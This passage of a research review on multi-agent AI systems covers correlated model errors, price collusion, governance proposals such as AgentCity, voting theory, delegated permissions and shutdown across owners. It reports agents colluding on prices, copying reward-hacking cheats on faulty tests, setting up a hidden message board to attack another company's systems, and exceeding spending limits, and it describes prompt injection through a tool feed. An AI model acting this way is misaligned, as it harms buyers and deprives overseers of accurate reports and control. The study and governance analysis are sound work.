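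The pattern is much the same for questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but voting could not identify which one. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

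### Does mixing models help?

Mixing different models can improve a group's results, but how much depends on the task. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), groups of mixed models beat the best single model on a test of formal logic, by up to 14 percentage points with eight agents. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found much smaller benefits on three other tests. On these, 30 copies of one model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent agents, and 30 agents of mixed models between 1.3 and 2.3. A likely reason for the difference is that agents can check a logical argument step by step once one of them has found it, but have no such steps to check when one of them is wrong about a fact.

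Mixing models can also weaken coordination. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six mixed teams all coordinated slightly worse than teams of identical models, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though most did better on tasks that needed no coordination. A mixed team may also fail to use its members' different strengths. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) put different leading models in teams without set roles. The teams sought consensus instead of making use of their best member, even when they knew which one it was.

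In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied coding teams in which one agent wrote programs and four others reviewed them over five rounds. The reviews cut security flaws by up to half overall, but some types of flaw became more common in the code that reviewers considered ready to use. The reviewers' scores had converged and no longer changed, even when the writer put a flaw back in. Mixing models from three developers didn't prevent this, because the models shared many blind spots.

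A company choosing a second model to check payments should therefore test whether the two models make different mistakes on its own invoices, because the fact that they come from different developers is weak evidence that they do.

### Keeping prices high together

Sellers that act alike can be as bad for buyers as a monopoly. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they read each other's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny.

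Economists call the second case *tacit collusion*. It should be fragile, because each seller can gain by undercutting the rest. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market of four sellers, each with a cost of 1.00, who would charge 1.33 under competition and 2.05 if they acted as a monopoly. If all charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each. High prices therefore last only if the sellers expect a price cut to cost them more later than it earns now.

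Lee ran this market for 200 rounds with cheap models from four developers, and the sellers couldn't communicate. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, four copies of a small Gemini model captured 72 per cent, and DeepSeek sellers captured 24 per cent. GPT-5 nano sellers captured none, but only because they charged even more than a monopoly would and lost customers.

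Mixing the models didn't reliably help buyers. Markets with two Gemini sellers were more collusive than the single-model markets for the same models, since Gemini opened with the highest prices and the others followed. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Although Gemini did the most to raise prices, it earned the least of the three collusive models, because its rivals charged a few cents less and it seldom retaliated.

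Other differences between sellers matter more than who developed their models. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these differences one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mostly with two sellers running on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed a "patient" seller to maximise its profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
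| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| One that sees more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simple learning program | 2–8% |
| One large and one small version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices didn't fall when the models differed in size, because the larger model set a price and the smaller one followed it. Access to data on a rival's past prices made a large difference, because a seller without it can't tell when to retaliate. This suggests that a marketplace could weaken collusion by hiding each seller's prices from the others, but buyers would still need to see them, and a seller's agent can pose as a buyer.

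Adding sellers is a less reliable remedy for collusion than the table suggests. Lee's four Claude sellers colluded strongly, and so did Anthropic's groups of three to eight. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also found that language models could keep prices above the near-cost level economists expect when two sellers offer identical goods, depending on how the models were set up and which competitors they faced.

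### How cheating spreads

Agents can copy bad conduct, as they can copy prices, by seeing what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that accepted only a wrong answer. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test, or by stopping to report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

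Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their colleagues' code, and an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In some teams, a third of the members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated when they didn't. No agent had the authority to permit cheating, but the automatic check rewarded it and so in effect permitted it.

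Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68 per cent of agents still copied it, down from 96 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. The record suggested what the group tolerates, but it also showed agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Removing rejected cheats from the record would take that method away, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

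Warnings from honest colleagues worked well if they came early. After a colleague warned them in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record carried no labels, compared with 82 per cent when it listed the cheat as accepted. In a team with one cheat and no labels, a second warning reduced the number of cheating agents from 12 to 2 out of 80.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Part of this gap may arise because an agent that cheats early can lead its neighbours to cheat and is then counted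 as having cheating neighbours. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause and effect.

The spread also had limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation. The rate was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with the first one's notes. The comparable rate when no cheat had been accepted was 32 per cent.

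Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and behavior varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A good record on one kind of task may therefore not carry over to another.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a similar pattern outside such experiments. During security tests, a group of OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board and attacked another company's systems, and some of them justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. He concludes, as do Bariach and Law (2026) in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, that testing agents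 one at a time can't show that a group of them will be safe. He recommends monitoring agents with a model from a different family. The evidence on shared blind spots suggests that this will help less than hoped, but it should at least avoid using a monitor that is inclined to misbehave in exactly the same ways as the agents.

### A few agents with most of the influence

Vaid planted the agent that started the spread in each network. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) looked at whether some agents become more influential than others when none is planted. They ran groups of 8 to 512 agents that all had the same model, instructions and tools, and recorded every claim and every later claim that revised, disputed or built on it.

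Contributions grew more unequal as groups grew larger. In the largest groups, the most active tenth of the agents that took part did about 34 per cent of the work, 24 percentage points more than an equal share. Venkatesh and Cui's explanation is that agents prefer to respond to claims that have already attracted responses. If claim $i$ has had $x_i$ responses, the next agent picks it with probability

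$$\frac{x_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j x_j^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures the strength of this preference. Take three claims with 8, 1 and 1 responses. If $\beta$ is 0, the next agent is equally likely to pick any of them. If it is 1, the popular claim gets the next response 80 per cent of the time, and if it is 2, 97 per cent. An agent whose early claim catches on is then drawn into more and more of the discussion, even though it is no better than the others.

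These figures measure how much agents contributed, which isn't quite the same as power. An agent may write a lot because others keep disputing its claims. The busiest tenth of agents would contribute more than 10 per cent by chance alone, and some groups had a central agent through which the others communicated. The models, such as GPT-4o mini, are also old.

The concentration went along with worse results. Agents in large groups kept opening new lines of argument but rarely combined them. Small groups took about 21 steps that merged lines of argument for every 100 that expanded a discussion, compared with about 7 in the longest discussions in groups of 512. The runs with the most intense activity failed 68 per cent of the time. Venkatesh and Cui tried a rule that pauses new arguments when too many are open and requires agents to merge the existing ones. It raised success rates by 2 to 12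 per cent and reduced the share of the most active agents, without putting any agent in charge.

An agent's influence can also continue after the agent is gone. In a second experiment, Ganesh and colleagues had four agents assess job applicants over five rounds. Each agent saw what the others had written, and no supervisor combined their views. For two rounds, one agent had instructions to favour applicants according to ethnic or gender stereotypes. The other three adopted its bias, which remained after the instructions were removed. Replacing a bad agent is therefore not enough if the other agents keep their memory of the discussion, and they would have to start again from the original applications.

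## AgentCity: separate bodies to make rules, carry them out and judge

Anthropic's price-fixing sellers and Vaid's cheating programmers had no institution to make rules or punish violations. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a kind of constitution for large groups of agents with different owners. The agents vote on the rules for their joint work, fixed software carries out the rules, and humans judge misconduct and hold the owners responsible for it.

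The rules are *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep so that none of them can secretly alter it. A smart contract can hold €100 for a translation and release the money once the work passes certain checks. Anyone can read the contract, but the reasoning of the agents that voted for it is hard to inspect. Ruan and Zhang worry about a "Logic Monopoly", in which agents plan, carry out and evaluate their own work and no human can follow what they are doing.

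### From the accounts department to the constitution

The idea resembles the separation of duties that companies use against fraud, which David Clark and David Wilson made part of computer security in 1987. In their example, a purchase has four steps: approving the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and approving the payment. Someone who controls all four can pay an invented company for goods that never arrive. If a different person does each step, the four have to conspire to commit the same fraud. Their model also lets people change important records only through approved programs, and whoever approves a program may not run it.

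Constitutions apply a similar idea to whole governments. Sunstein (2025) describes the separation of powers as six separate rules, because each of the three branches must stay out of the work of the other two. He quotes Madison, who called the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny".

Unlike a government's executive, AgentCity's is software. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that the framers of the American constitution relied on the friction of human institutions to resist concentrated power. An official can refuse or delay an outrageous order. AgentCity's software blocks contracts that break a written rule, but it carries out any other contract, however unwise.

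### One task from proposal to payment

Suppose the agents of several firms are writing a safety manual together, and one agent proposes having it translated into Polish for at most €100. Once the proposal has five sponsors, an agent called the Regulator publishes data on past performance. The agents then hold a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds, speaking in random order. They vote by ranking all the versions of the proposal, and the vote counts if at least 60 per cent of them take part.

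Software checks that the winning version stays within budget, needs only skills that some agent has, respects the separation of the branches and puts the tasks in a workable order. Another agent, the Codifier, turns the proposal into a contract by filling in a template, and a program compares the contract with the proposal item by item. Each part of a large job goes through the whole procedure again.

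Agents now bid for the translation. With the default weights, a bid scores

$$0.6 \times \text{reputation} \times \text{skill match} + 0.4 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{price}}{\text{budget}}\right).$$

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and newcomers start at 0.5. An agent with a perfect skill match and a reputation of 0.9 that bids €80 scores 0.62. An equally skilled newcomer that bids €50 scores 0.50 and would have to bid less than €20 to win. The formula rewards reliability but makes it hard for new agents to win work.

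The winner does the translation and submits a digital fingerprint of its work log before anyone evaluates the result, so it can't rewrite the log afterwards. A program called the Guardian freezes the task if the agent behaves very differently from usual. For valuable tasks, several agents do the same work, the software compares their results, and humans decide disputed cases.

If everything passes, the contract updates the winner's reputation and makes the payment. A 2 per cent fee reduces the €80 to €78.40 (ignoring a further insurance charge), and a common treasury adds a 20 per cent bonus for the winner's high reputation, bringing the payment to €94.08. Ruan and Zhang estimate that with the default settings the treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so humans would soon have to change the rates.

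If the agent has cheated, a panel of human adjudicators can take some of the deposit behind it, so its owner bears the loss.

### Who may change which rules

AgentCity has three levels of rules, and each level must comply with those above it.

| Level | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational contracts | The system's purpose and hard limits, the register of agents and owners, the clerks' powers | Humans |
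| Meta-contracts | The procedures for voting, doing the work and judging | Humans |
| Operational contracts | Tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Agents, by vote |

Humans also set the deposits, the quorums, the bidding weights and how quickly reputations change. If agents could vote on that last setting, they could make their own bad records fade. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that agents therefore govern only their tasks, not their institutions.

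Four built-in *clerk* agents run the system's procedures. The Registrar records who owns each agent, the Speaker runs the debates, the Regulator supplies evidence and inspects the process, and the Codifier writes the contracts. Clerks can't vote or hold deposits, and humans set limits on what each may do. But the Regulator's evidence can sway a debate, and a dishonest Codifier could hide a back door in a contract. Ruan and Zhang mostly assume that clerks are trustworthy. They estimate that if an attacker controlled both the Codifier and the program that compiles its contracts, a back door would survive every check 50 to 70 per cent of the time, but this figure is a guess about how often human reviewers would miss it.

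The separation is weakest in the human panel, which can amend the constitution, freeze work and order sanctions, and so holds some of each power that Madison wanted to keep apart. The panel has at least five members, who may not judge cases involving their own agents and can lose their deposits if two thirds of the panel vote against them. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67 to 80 per cent of the value of a mission (a whole project made up of many tasks), and they call such bribery irrational. But someone who could steal the whole value of a $100,000 mission would still profit after paying $80,000 in bribes.

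### One producer, one owner and 63 per cent

The Regulator also has to stop any one producer (an agent that does tasks, as opposed to a clerk) from taking nearly all of a mission's work. It uses a measure of concentration from competition policy, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index $H$, which is the sum of the squares of all the producers' shares. With $n$ producers, $H$ lies between $1/n$, when all have equal shares, and 1, when one has everything. The fairness score is

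$$1000\left(1 - \frac{H - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}\right),$$

and by default it must be at least 600. If one producer takes a large share and the rest split what remains equally, the largest share this allows is

$$\sqrt{0.4} + \frac{1-\sqrt{0.4}}{n}.$$

That is about 66 per cent with 15 producers and approaches 63 per cent, the figure Ruan and Zhang give, as the number of producers grows. The limit prevents a monopoly but still lets one agent do almost twice as much work as all the others combined.

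It also applies to agents, not owners. If one owner has three agents that each do a third of the tasks, that owner gets all the work, yet with 15 producers the fairness score is still a comfortable 714.

Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, proves that this problem affects any system that shares out turns without considering who owns the agents. If $N$ agents get equal turns, an owner of $m$ agents gets $m/N$ of the turns. For example, if nine owners have one agent each and a tenth has eleven, the tenth gets 55 per cent of the turns. Giving each owner an equal quota would reduce this to 10 per cent, however many agents the tenth owner added, though some capacity might go unused.

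Unequal turns can also cause monitoring errors. Fernandez shows that an agent with far more turns than usual may reach unfamiliar situations and seem to have changed its behaviour when it hasn't. AgentCity's Guardian could make this mistake because it compares agents with their own past behaviour.

Quotas per owner require knowing who owns which agent. AgentCity's register records this, but every agent gets one vote. Registering an agent takes a refundable deposit worth about $2.50 in the prototype, so an owner could add 201 agents to a group of 200 for about $500 and win every vote. Ruan and Zhang say the prototype's deposits are only illustrative. Larger deposits would make this Sybil attack more expensive, but would also favour rich owners. One vote per owner would be a better defence if the Registrar could recognise an owner posing as several companies.

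### What voting can achieve

Ruan and Zhang want agents to rank all the options because most existing systems make decisions more crudely. They cite *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024), which surveyed 52 systems. Most of these either let one agent decide, which the survey calls "dictatorial", or used plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins.

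*AgentCity* puts the share at 68 per cent, but its references are unreliable. It credits the survey to two other people and says the accompanying experiments tested the Copeland and Schulze voting rules. Zhao and colleagues instead tested two related rules, minimax and ranked pairs, so their results don't directly support Copeland's rule, which AgentCity uses. In their experiments on multiple-choice exams, voting generally beat a single agent, sometimes with only three voters, but with some models no rule helped much.

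Rankings can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose three agents rank a cheap, a fast and a green courier.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | Fast | Green |
| 2 | Fast | Green | Cheap |
| 3 | Green | Cheap | Fast |

Two of the three agents prefer cheap to fast, two prefer fast to green, and two prefer green to cheap. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, in which the majority's preferences are circular even though each agent's are consistent.

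If the agents compared two couriers at a time, whoever set the order could choose the winner. The cheap courier beats the fast one and then loses to the green one, but if the vote starts with fast against green, the fast courier wins and then loses to the cheap one. Copeland's rule removes this power by making all the comparisons at once and choosing the option that wins the most. Here each courier wins one comparison, so all three tie. AgentCity breaks ties by choosing the option whose worst defeat is narrowest, but every courier loses once by two votes to one, so they remain tied. The result then depends on whoever wrote the next tie-break rule.

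Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids all such problems. He considered rules that turn any set of rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Such a rule should put A above B if every voter does, and its ranking of A and B should depend only on how voters rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions make one voter a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. The couriers show why the last condition is hard to meet. Whichever courier wins, a majority prefers one of the losers and would choose that loser if the other withdrew.

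Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more options can win and the voting rule involves no chance, either one voter is a dictator or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the cheap courier wins ties, which gives agent 2 its last choice. If agent 2 pretends to prefer green to fast, green beats both other couriers and agent 2 gets its second choice. The theorem does not apply to Feigenbaum and colleagues' payments to networks, because they assume that each network cares only about its profit, whereas voters may rank the options in any order.

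Voting can still be useful despite both theorems, because cycles don't arise in every vote and a successful lie usually requires knowing how others will vote. AgentCity's straw poll could give agents that knowledge if they saw its results. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge the second theorem and claim only that their system makes manipulation expensive.

AgentCity also proposes to catch groups of agents that vote together by looking for suspiciously similar rankings. This may produce many false alarms. There are 120 ways to rank five options, so 200 agents ranking them at random would produce about 166 identical pairs by chance. Honest language models may well agree more often than that. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Korecki and colleagues, 2024) found that agents running on GPT-4 and Llama 2 made more uniform choices than human voters. Agents that do collude might avoid detection by agreeing only on their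 first choice and shuffling the rest.

### An experiment without results

In April 2026, Ruan and Zhang published 23 predictions for their main experiment, but no results. They had run only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts, and had not yet chosen a language model.

In the planned experiment, 200 agents will share a pool of resources and work on 250 tasks. Sixty per cent of the agents will have cooperative instructions, 25 per cent will be self-interested and 15 per cent will be hostile. Halfway through, the experimenters will add 15 more hostile agents, five of which will vote as a bloc, and remove 20 agents with high reputations. Ruan and Zhang predict that the full system will complete more than 80 per cent of its project stages and that a group without rules will complete less than 40 per cent.

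They also plan to test two versions in between, one with rules written only in the agents' instructions and one with contracts but no financial incentives or judges. No version has humans write the task rules and software enforce them. So if the full system does well, the experiment won't show whether letting agents make their own rules helped, or whether any enforced rules would have worked as well. A program with fixed rules will also stand in for the human judges, so the experiment can't show how well real people would judge.

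### Three bodies and one model

The case for separating powers extends beyond AgentCity. In *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, Mann (2026) considers an algorithm that sets the rules for its own operation, carries them out and decides whether the results are acceptable. He argues that separating these powers protects organisations and the people AI systems affect. Andy Hall makes a similar objection to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. He calls the arrangement "enlightened absolutism" because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at any time.

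But a rule-maker, a worker and a judge that all run on one model are likely to miss the same errors, as Seymour and Claudius did. AgentCity partly avoids this by using ordinary code and human judges. It still relies on language models to check some of the work, and Ruan and Zhang calculate how much protection is lost if the checkers share a model. Suppose each of three honest checkers notices a subtle fraud with probability $p$, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. At least one notices with probability

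$$1 - \left[\rho(1-p) + (1-\rho)(1-p)^3\right].$$

If $p$ is 0.5, three independent checkers notice 87.5 per cent of frauds, while three that always agree notice 50 per cent. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.39 between different models, three checkers notice about 73 per cent.

Even these figures seem too high, because they are correct only if one objection is enough to stop a fraud. AgentCity accepts a result when two of the three checkers agree on it. If stopping a fraud takes two objections, three independent checkers stop only half of the frauds, the same as a single checker.

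Weaker checks require larger deposits. An agent that cheats loses only about a third of its deposit, and only if someone notices. Allowing for some dishonest checkers, Ruan and Zhang calculate that it would take a deposit of about $376,000 to deter an agent from stealing the value of a $100,000 mission, or $631,000 if the checkers always agree. Few small firms could afford either, so the work would go to wealthy owners. The prototype's smallest deposit deters only thefts worth less than about ten cents. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024), an earlier blockchain proposal, relies on mandatory insurance, which could require less money from each owner.

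### Reasonable owners and readable rules

Ruan and Zhang's central argument is that if each agent serves its owner and most owners are reasonable, the whole group will serve human interests. This doesn't follow, because Anthropic's sellers each served an owner who reasonably wanted profit, and together they kept prices high. Their owners would have had no reason to complain, and the buyers who paid those prices would have no vote in AgentCity unless they also had agents there. Ruan and Zhang do acknowledge that a majority of hostile owners could take over the rule-making.

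Publishing the rules is of limited help because someone still has to read them. In Ruan and Zhang's example, a mission connects 50 small programs through 150 links. An auditor who spends five minutes on each link needs 12.5 hours, longer than most missions last. The blockchain lets a firm see otherwise hidden links inside another firm's system, but doesn't make them quicker to check. It also doesn't show whether each program works properly or why the agents voted as they did.

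Ruan and Zhang both work for the NetX Foundation, a blockchain organisation, so they have an interest in finding uses for blockchains. A company that owns all its agents could get the same separation from ordinary code and a database whose records nobody can edit. A blockchain is more useful when the agents have different owners who don't trust any one owner to keep the records, but it may also have a powerful operator. AgentCity runs on a type of blockchain that relies on a *sequencer*, a service that puts transactions in order. Ruan and Zhang assume that the sequencer does this honestly, and their design suspends normal work if the sequencer is down for more than half an hour.

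## Agents with different owners: who can set limits and who answers for harm

AgentCity relies on a register of owners and on human adjudicators who can freeze work and order sanctions. Companies whose agents meet in an ordinary marketplace or on the open web may have neither. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) classifies such encounters by how much governance the agents' owners share. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, produced the framework for the Australian government.

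The framework has three tiers. Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, which they write themselves or accept from a platform. In *open environments*, agents deal with unknown parties over public infrastructure, and the only common rules are standards that some owners have chosen to adopt. A company's tier depends on where it lets its agents operate, not on how capable they are.

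### One server purchase in three settings

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers in an online marketplace. While the agent spends several days negotiating with a supplier's agent, a manager realises that she meant to authorise only $10,000 and corrects the limit in the company's permission system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000.

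Suppose first that the seller had been another department of the same company. The company could have made its software check the limit again at payment. If the deal had gone through anyway, the company could have read both agents' logs, stopped both agents and sent the servers back.

In the marketplace, the buyer can still make its own agent check again before committing, which would have prevented this mistake. But the buyer can't undo the deal. The supplier may already have shipped the servers, and the buyer can't stop the supplier's agent or read its logs. The buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could also impose a cooling-off period. It could make both agents restate the terms before closing, because two companies may mean different things by "deadline" or "authorised". A shared log would help too, if each company signed the record of what its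 own agents did. The company couldn't later disown a record it had signed, though the signature wouldn't prove the record was true.

On the open web, no platform imposes a cooling-off period or hears disputes, and the buyer may not know who owns the other agent. Reputation scores are a poor substitute, because one agent can register several identities that vouch for each other. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 per owner.

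| Control | Within one company | In a shared marketplace | On the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The company sets them for both agents | Each company sets its own agent's; the platform can delay deals | Each company sets its own agent's |
| Logs | The company sees everything | Each company sees its own half, unless the platform joins them | Each company sees its own half |
| Suspension | The company can stop both agents | Each company can stop its own; the platform can pause trading | Each company can stop its own |
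| Identity checks | The company issues the identities | The platform can verify owners | Possible only if both sides use the same voluntary standard |

Other organisations could supply some of what is missing on the open web. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. For identity checks, Reid and colleagues found no agent equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a free service whose certificates let browsers verify websites. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise one. Cancelling an identity would still be difficult, because without a central provider nobody can notify everyone who might rely on it. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

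*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes identities that need no central issuer. Each agent would have a fingerprint of its model, a record of its normal behaviour, a cryptographic key and a time-limited authorisation from a responsible human. If someone secretly swapped the model, the agent's behaviour should no longer match the record. But Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register new agent identities at almost no cost, so much of the protection against Sybil attacks presumably comes from the link to a human. Somebody still has to check that this human exists and isn't using several names.

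A company can also avoid most of these problems by giving its agent a narrow task and few tools, and treating every stranger as hostile. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that businesses mostly restricted their customer-facing agents this way. But such an agent can't do much. For example, it could answer questions about servers, but the company wouldn't trust it to buy them.

### Passing on the right to spend $1,000

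The server deal went wrong because the agent relied on a permission that had changed. Many systems grant access through a token, a digital pass whose contents stay fixed after it is issued. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) instead treats delegation as a contract whose terms the software checks at every request. The first of its six kinds, *full* delegation, lets an agent do anything its principal may do. Four others limit the permission by scope, by condition (for example, only from inside the company's network), by time or by how many times agents may pass it on. The last requires several principals to approve the permission.

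Here is an invented example. Maria, an office manager, lets agent A spend $1,000, and A passes part of this right to agent B.

| Term | Maria to A | A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Office equipment | Printers |
| Limit | $1,000 | $400 |
| Condition | Approved suppliers only | Approved suppliers only |
| Expires | Friday evening | Wednesday evening |
| Passing it on | Once | Not allowed |
| Approval | Two of three department heads | None further |

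On Tuesday, B finds a printer for $380 at an approved supplier. The software follows the chain from B through A to Maria, checks that the order meets the terms of both links, and allows the purchase. On Thursday it would reject the same order, because B's permission will have expired even though A's won't have. If Maria withdraws A's permission on Monday, B's stops working too, since B's chain no longer leads to anyone who has authorised the spending. If A gives B a limit of $1,500, B still can't spend more than $1,000.

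In Ibrahim and Li's own example, Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour. To open a folder of design documents, the agent must belong to two sets at once:

$$\text{agents allowed} = \text{agents in scope} \cap \text{agents with a chain to an authorised person}.$$

The agent is in scope while it has an active session in the engineering department, which the folder belongs to. It has a valid chain because Bob may read the folder and has delegated to the agent. When the hour ends or the session leaves the department, the agent is no longer in both sets and loses access.

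Money needs a further safeguard. If A could give B and another agent, C, the right to spend $1,000 each, no agent's limit would exceed Maria's, but the three agents could together spend $3,000. This is the replication that Chen and colleagues found in coding assistants. To prevent it, the system has to deduct every payment from one shared balance. Ibrahim and Li's rules determine who may open or edit something but don't keep running totals, so a designer would have to add the balance as a condition.

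Narrow permissions also don't help if a more powerful agent does whatever a weaker one asks. B can't buy a $900 laptop, but it can ask A to buy one. If A assumes that Maria wants the laptop, B has in effect used A's permission, a problem that computer-security researchers call the *confused deputy*. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. A can prevent this by checking that Maria approved the purchase.

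Ibrahim and Li assume that all agents can reach a trusted central service that stores the permissions and answers every request. A company or a marketplace can run such a service. On the open web, the agents' owners would first have to agree on who runs the service, and that operator could grant or withdraw any agent's authority.

### Who can stop everything

Divided permissions limit the damage from a faulty or captured agent. An attacker who takes over B can get at most $400 worth of printers, and only until Wednesday. But as control spreads over more agents and owners, stopping all the agents becomes harder.

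This can happen even within one company. If someone shuts down a supervisor agent, its subagents may keep running unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop signal down to every subagent and giving each agent a fixed lifespan in case the signal gets lost.

The power to stop agents helps only if someone uses it in time. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while organising an event. A Claude agent then created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each spent more than eight hours on the search before a human ended it. The agents came from different developers, so mixing models didn't prevent the mistake from spreading.

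Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce human oversight. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* summarises discussions at a 2024 retreat, where participants expected agents with less human oversight to have a competitive advantage. They also thought that governing multi-agent systems would first require ways to identify agents, track them and assign liability.

When agents have different owners, someone who wants to stop them may lack the power to do so. Reid and colleagues describe an attacker who hides instructions in a popular tool, such as a market-data feed, that agents at dozens of companies use. The agents pass the instructions on in their summaries, even to companies that never used the tool. Each company can disconnect its own agents, but halting the spread would take joint action by the operators of tool registries, marketplaces and identity services.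 Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought these operators together. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that halted everything from the businesses it interrupted.

The operators would also have to decide how many of them must agree to a halt. To take invented numbers, suppose there are three operators, and each independently misses 10 per cent of emergencies and mistakenly wants to halt the system on 1 per cent of normal days. If any one of them can order a halt, the system keeps running in only 0.1 per cent of emergencies, but it halts needlessly on 3 per cent of normal days. If all three must agree, needless halts almost disappear, but the system keeps running in 27 per cent of emergencies. If two must agree, it keeps running in 2.8 per cent of emergencies and halts needlessly about once in nine years.

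The two-out-of-three rule also prevents a single captured operator from shutting down the system or blocking a shutdown. It works less well if all three operators rely on the same monitoring model.

### A named owner or a network of checks

Neely (2026) argues in *Agent networks* that every system of agents needs a named person who answers for all of it. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, asks business leaders whether they can name the executive who owns each system they run, "not just the vendor model inside it".

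Neely was replying to Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), who suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. They place much of the intelligence in the rules and procedures that connect the agents, and think a human, an AI or a group can fill a role equally well. Neely agrees that this is true of the quality of the work, but not of accountability.

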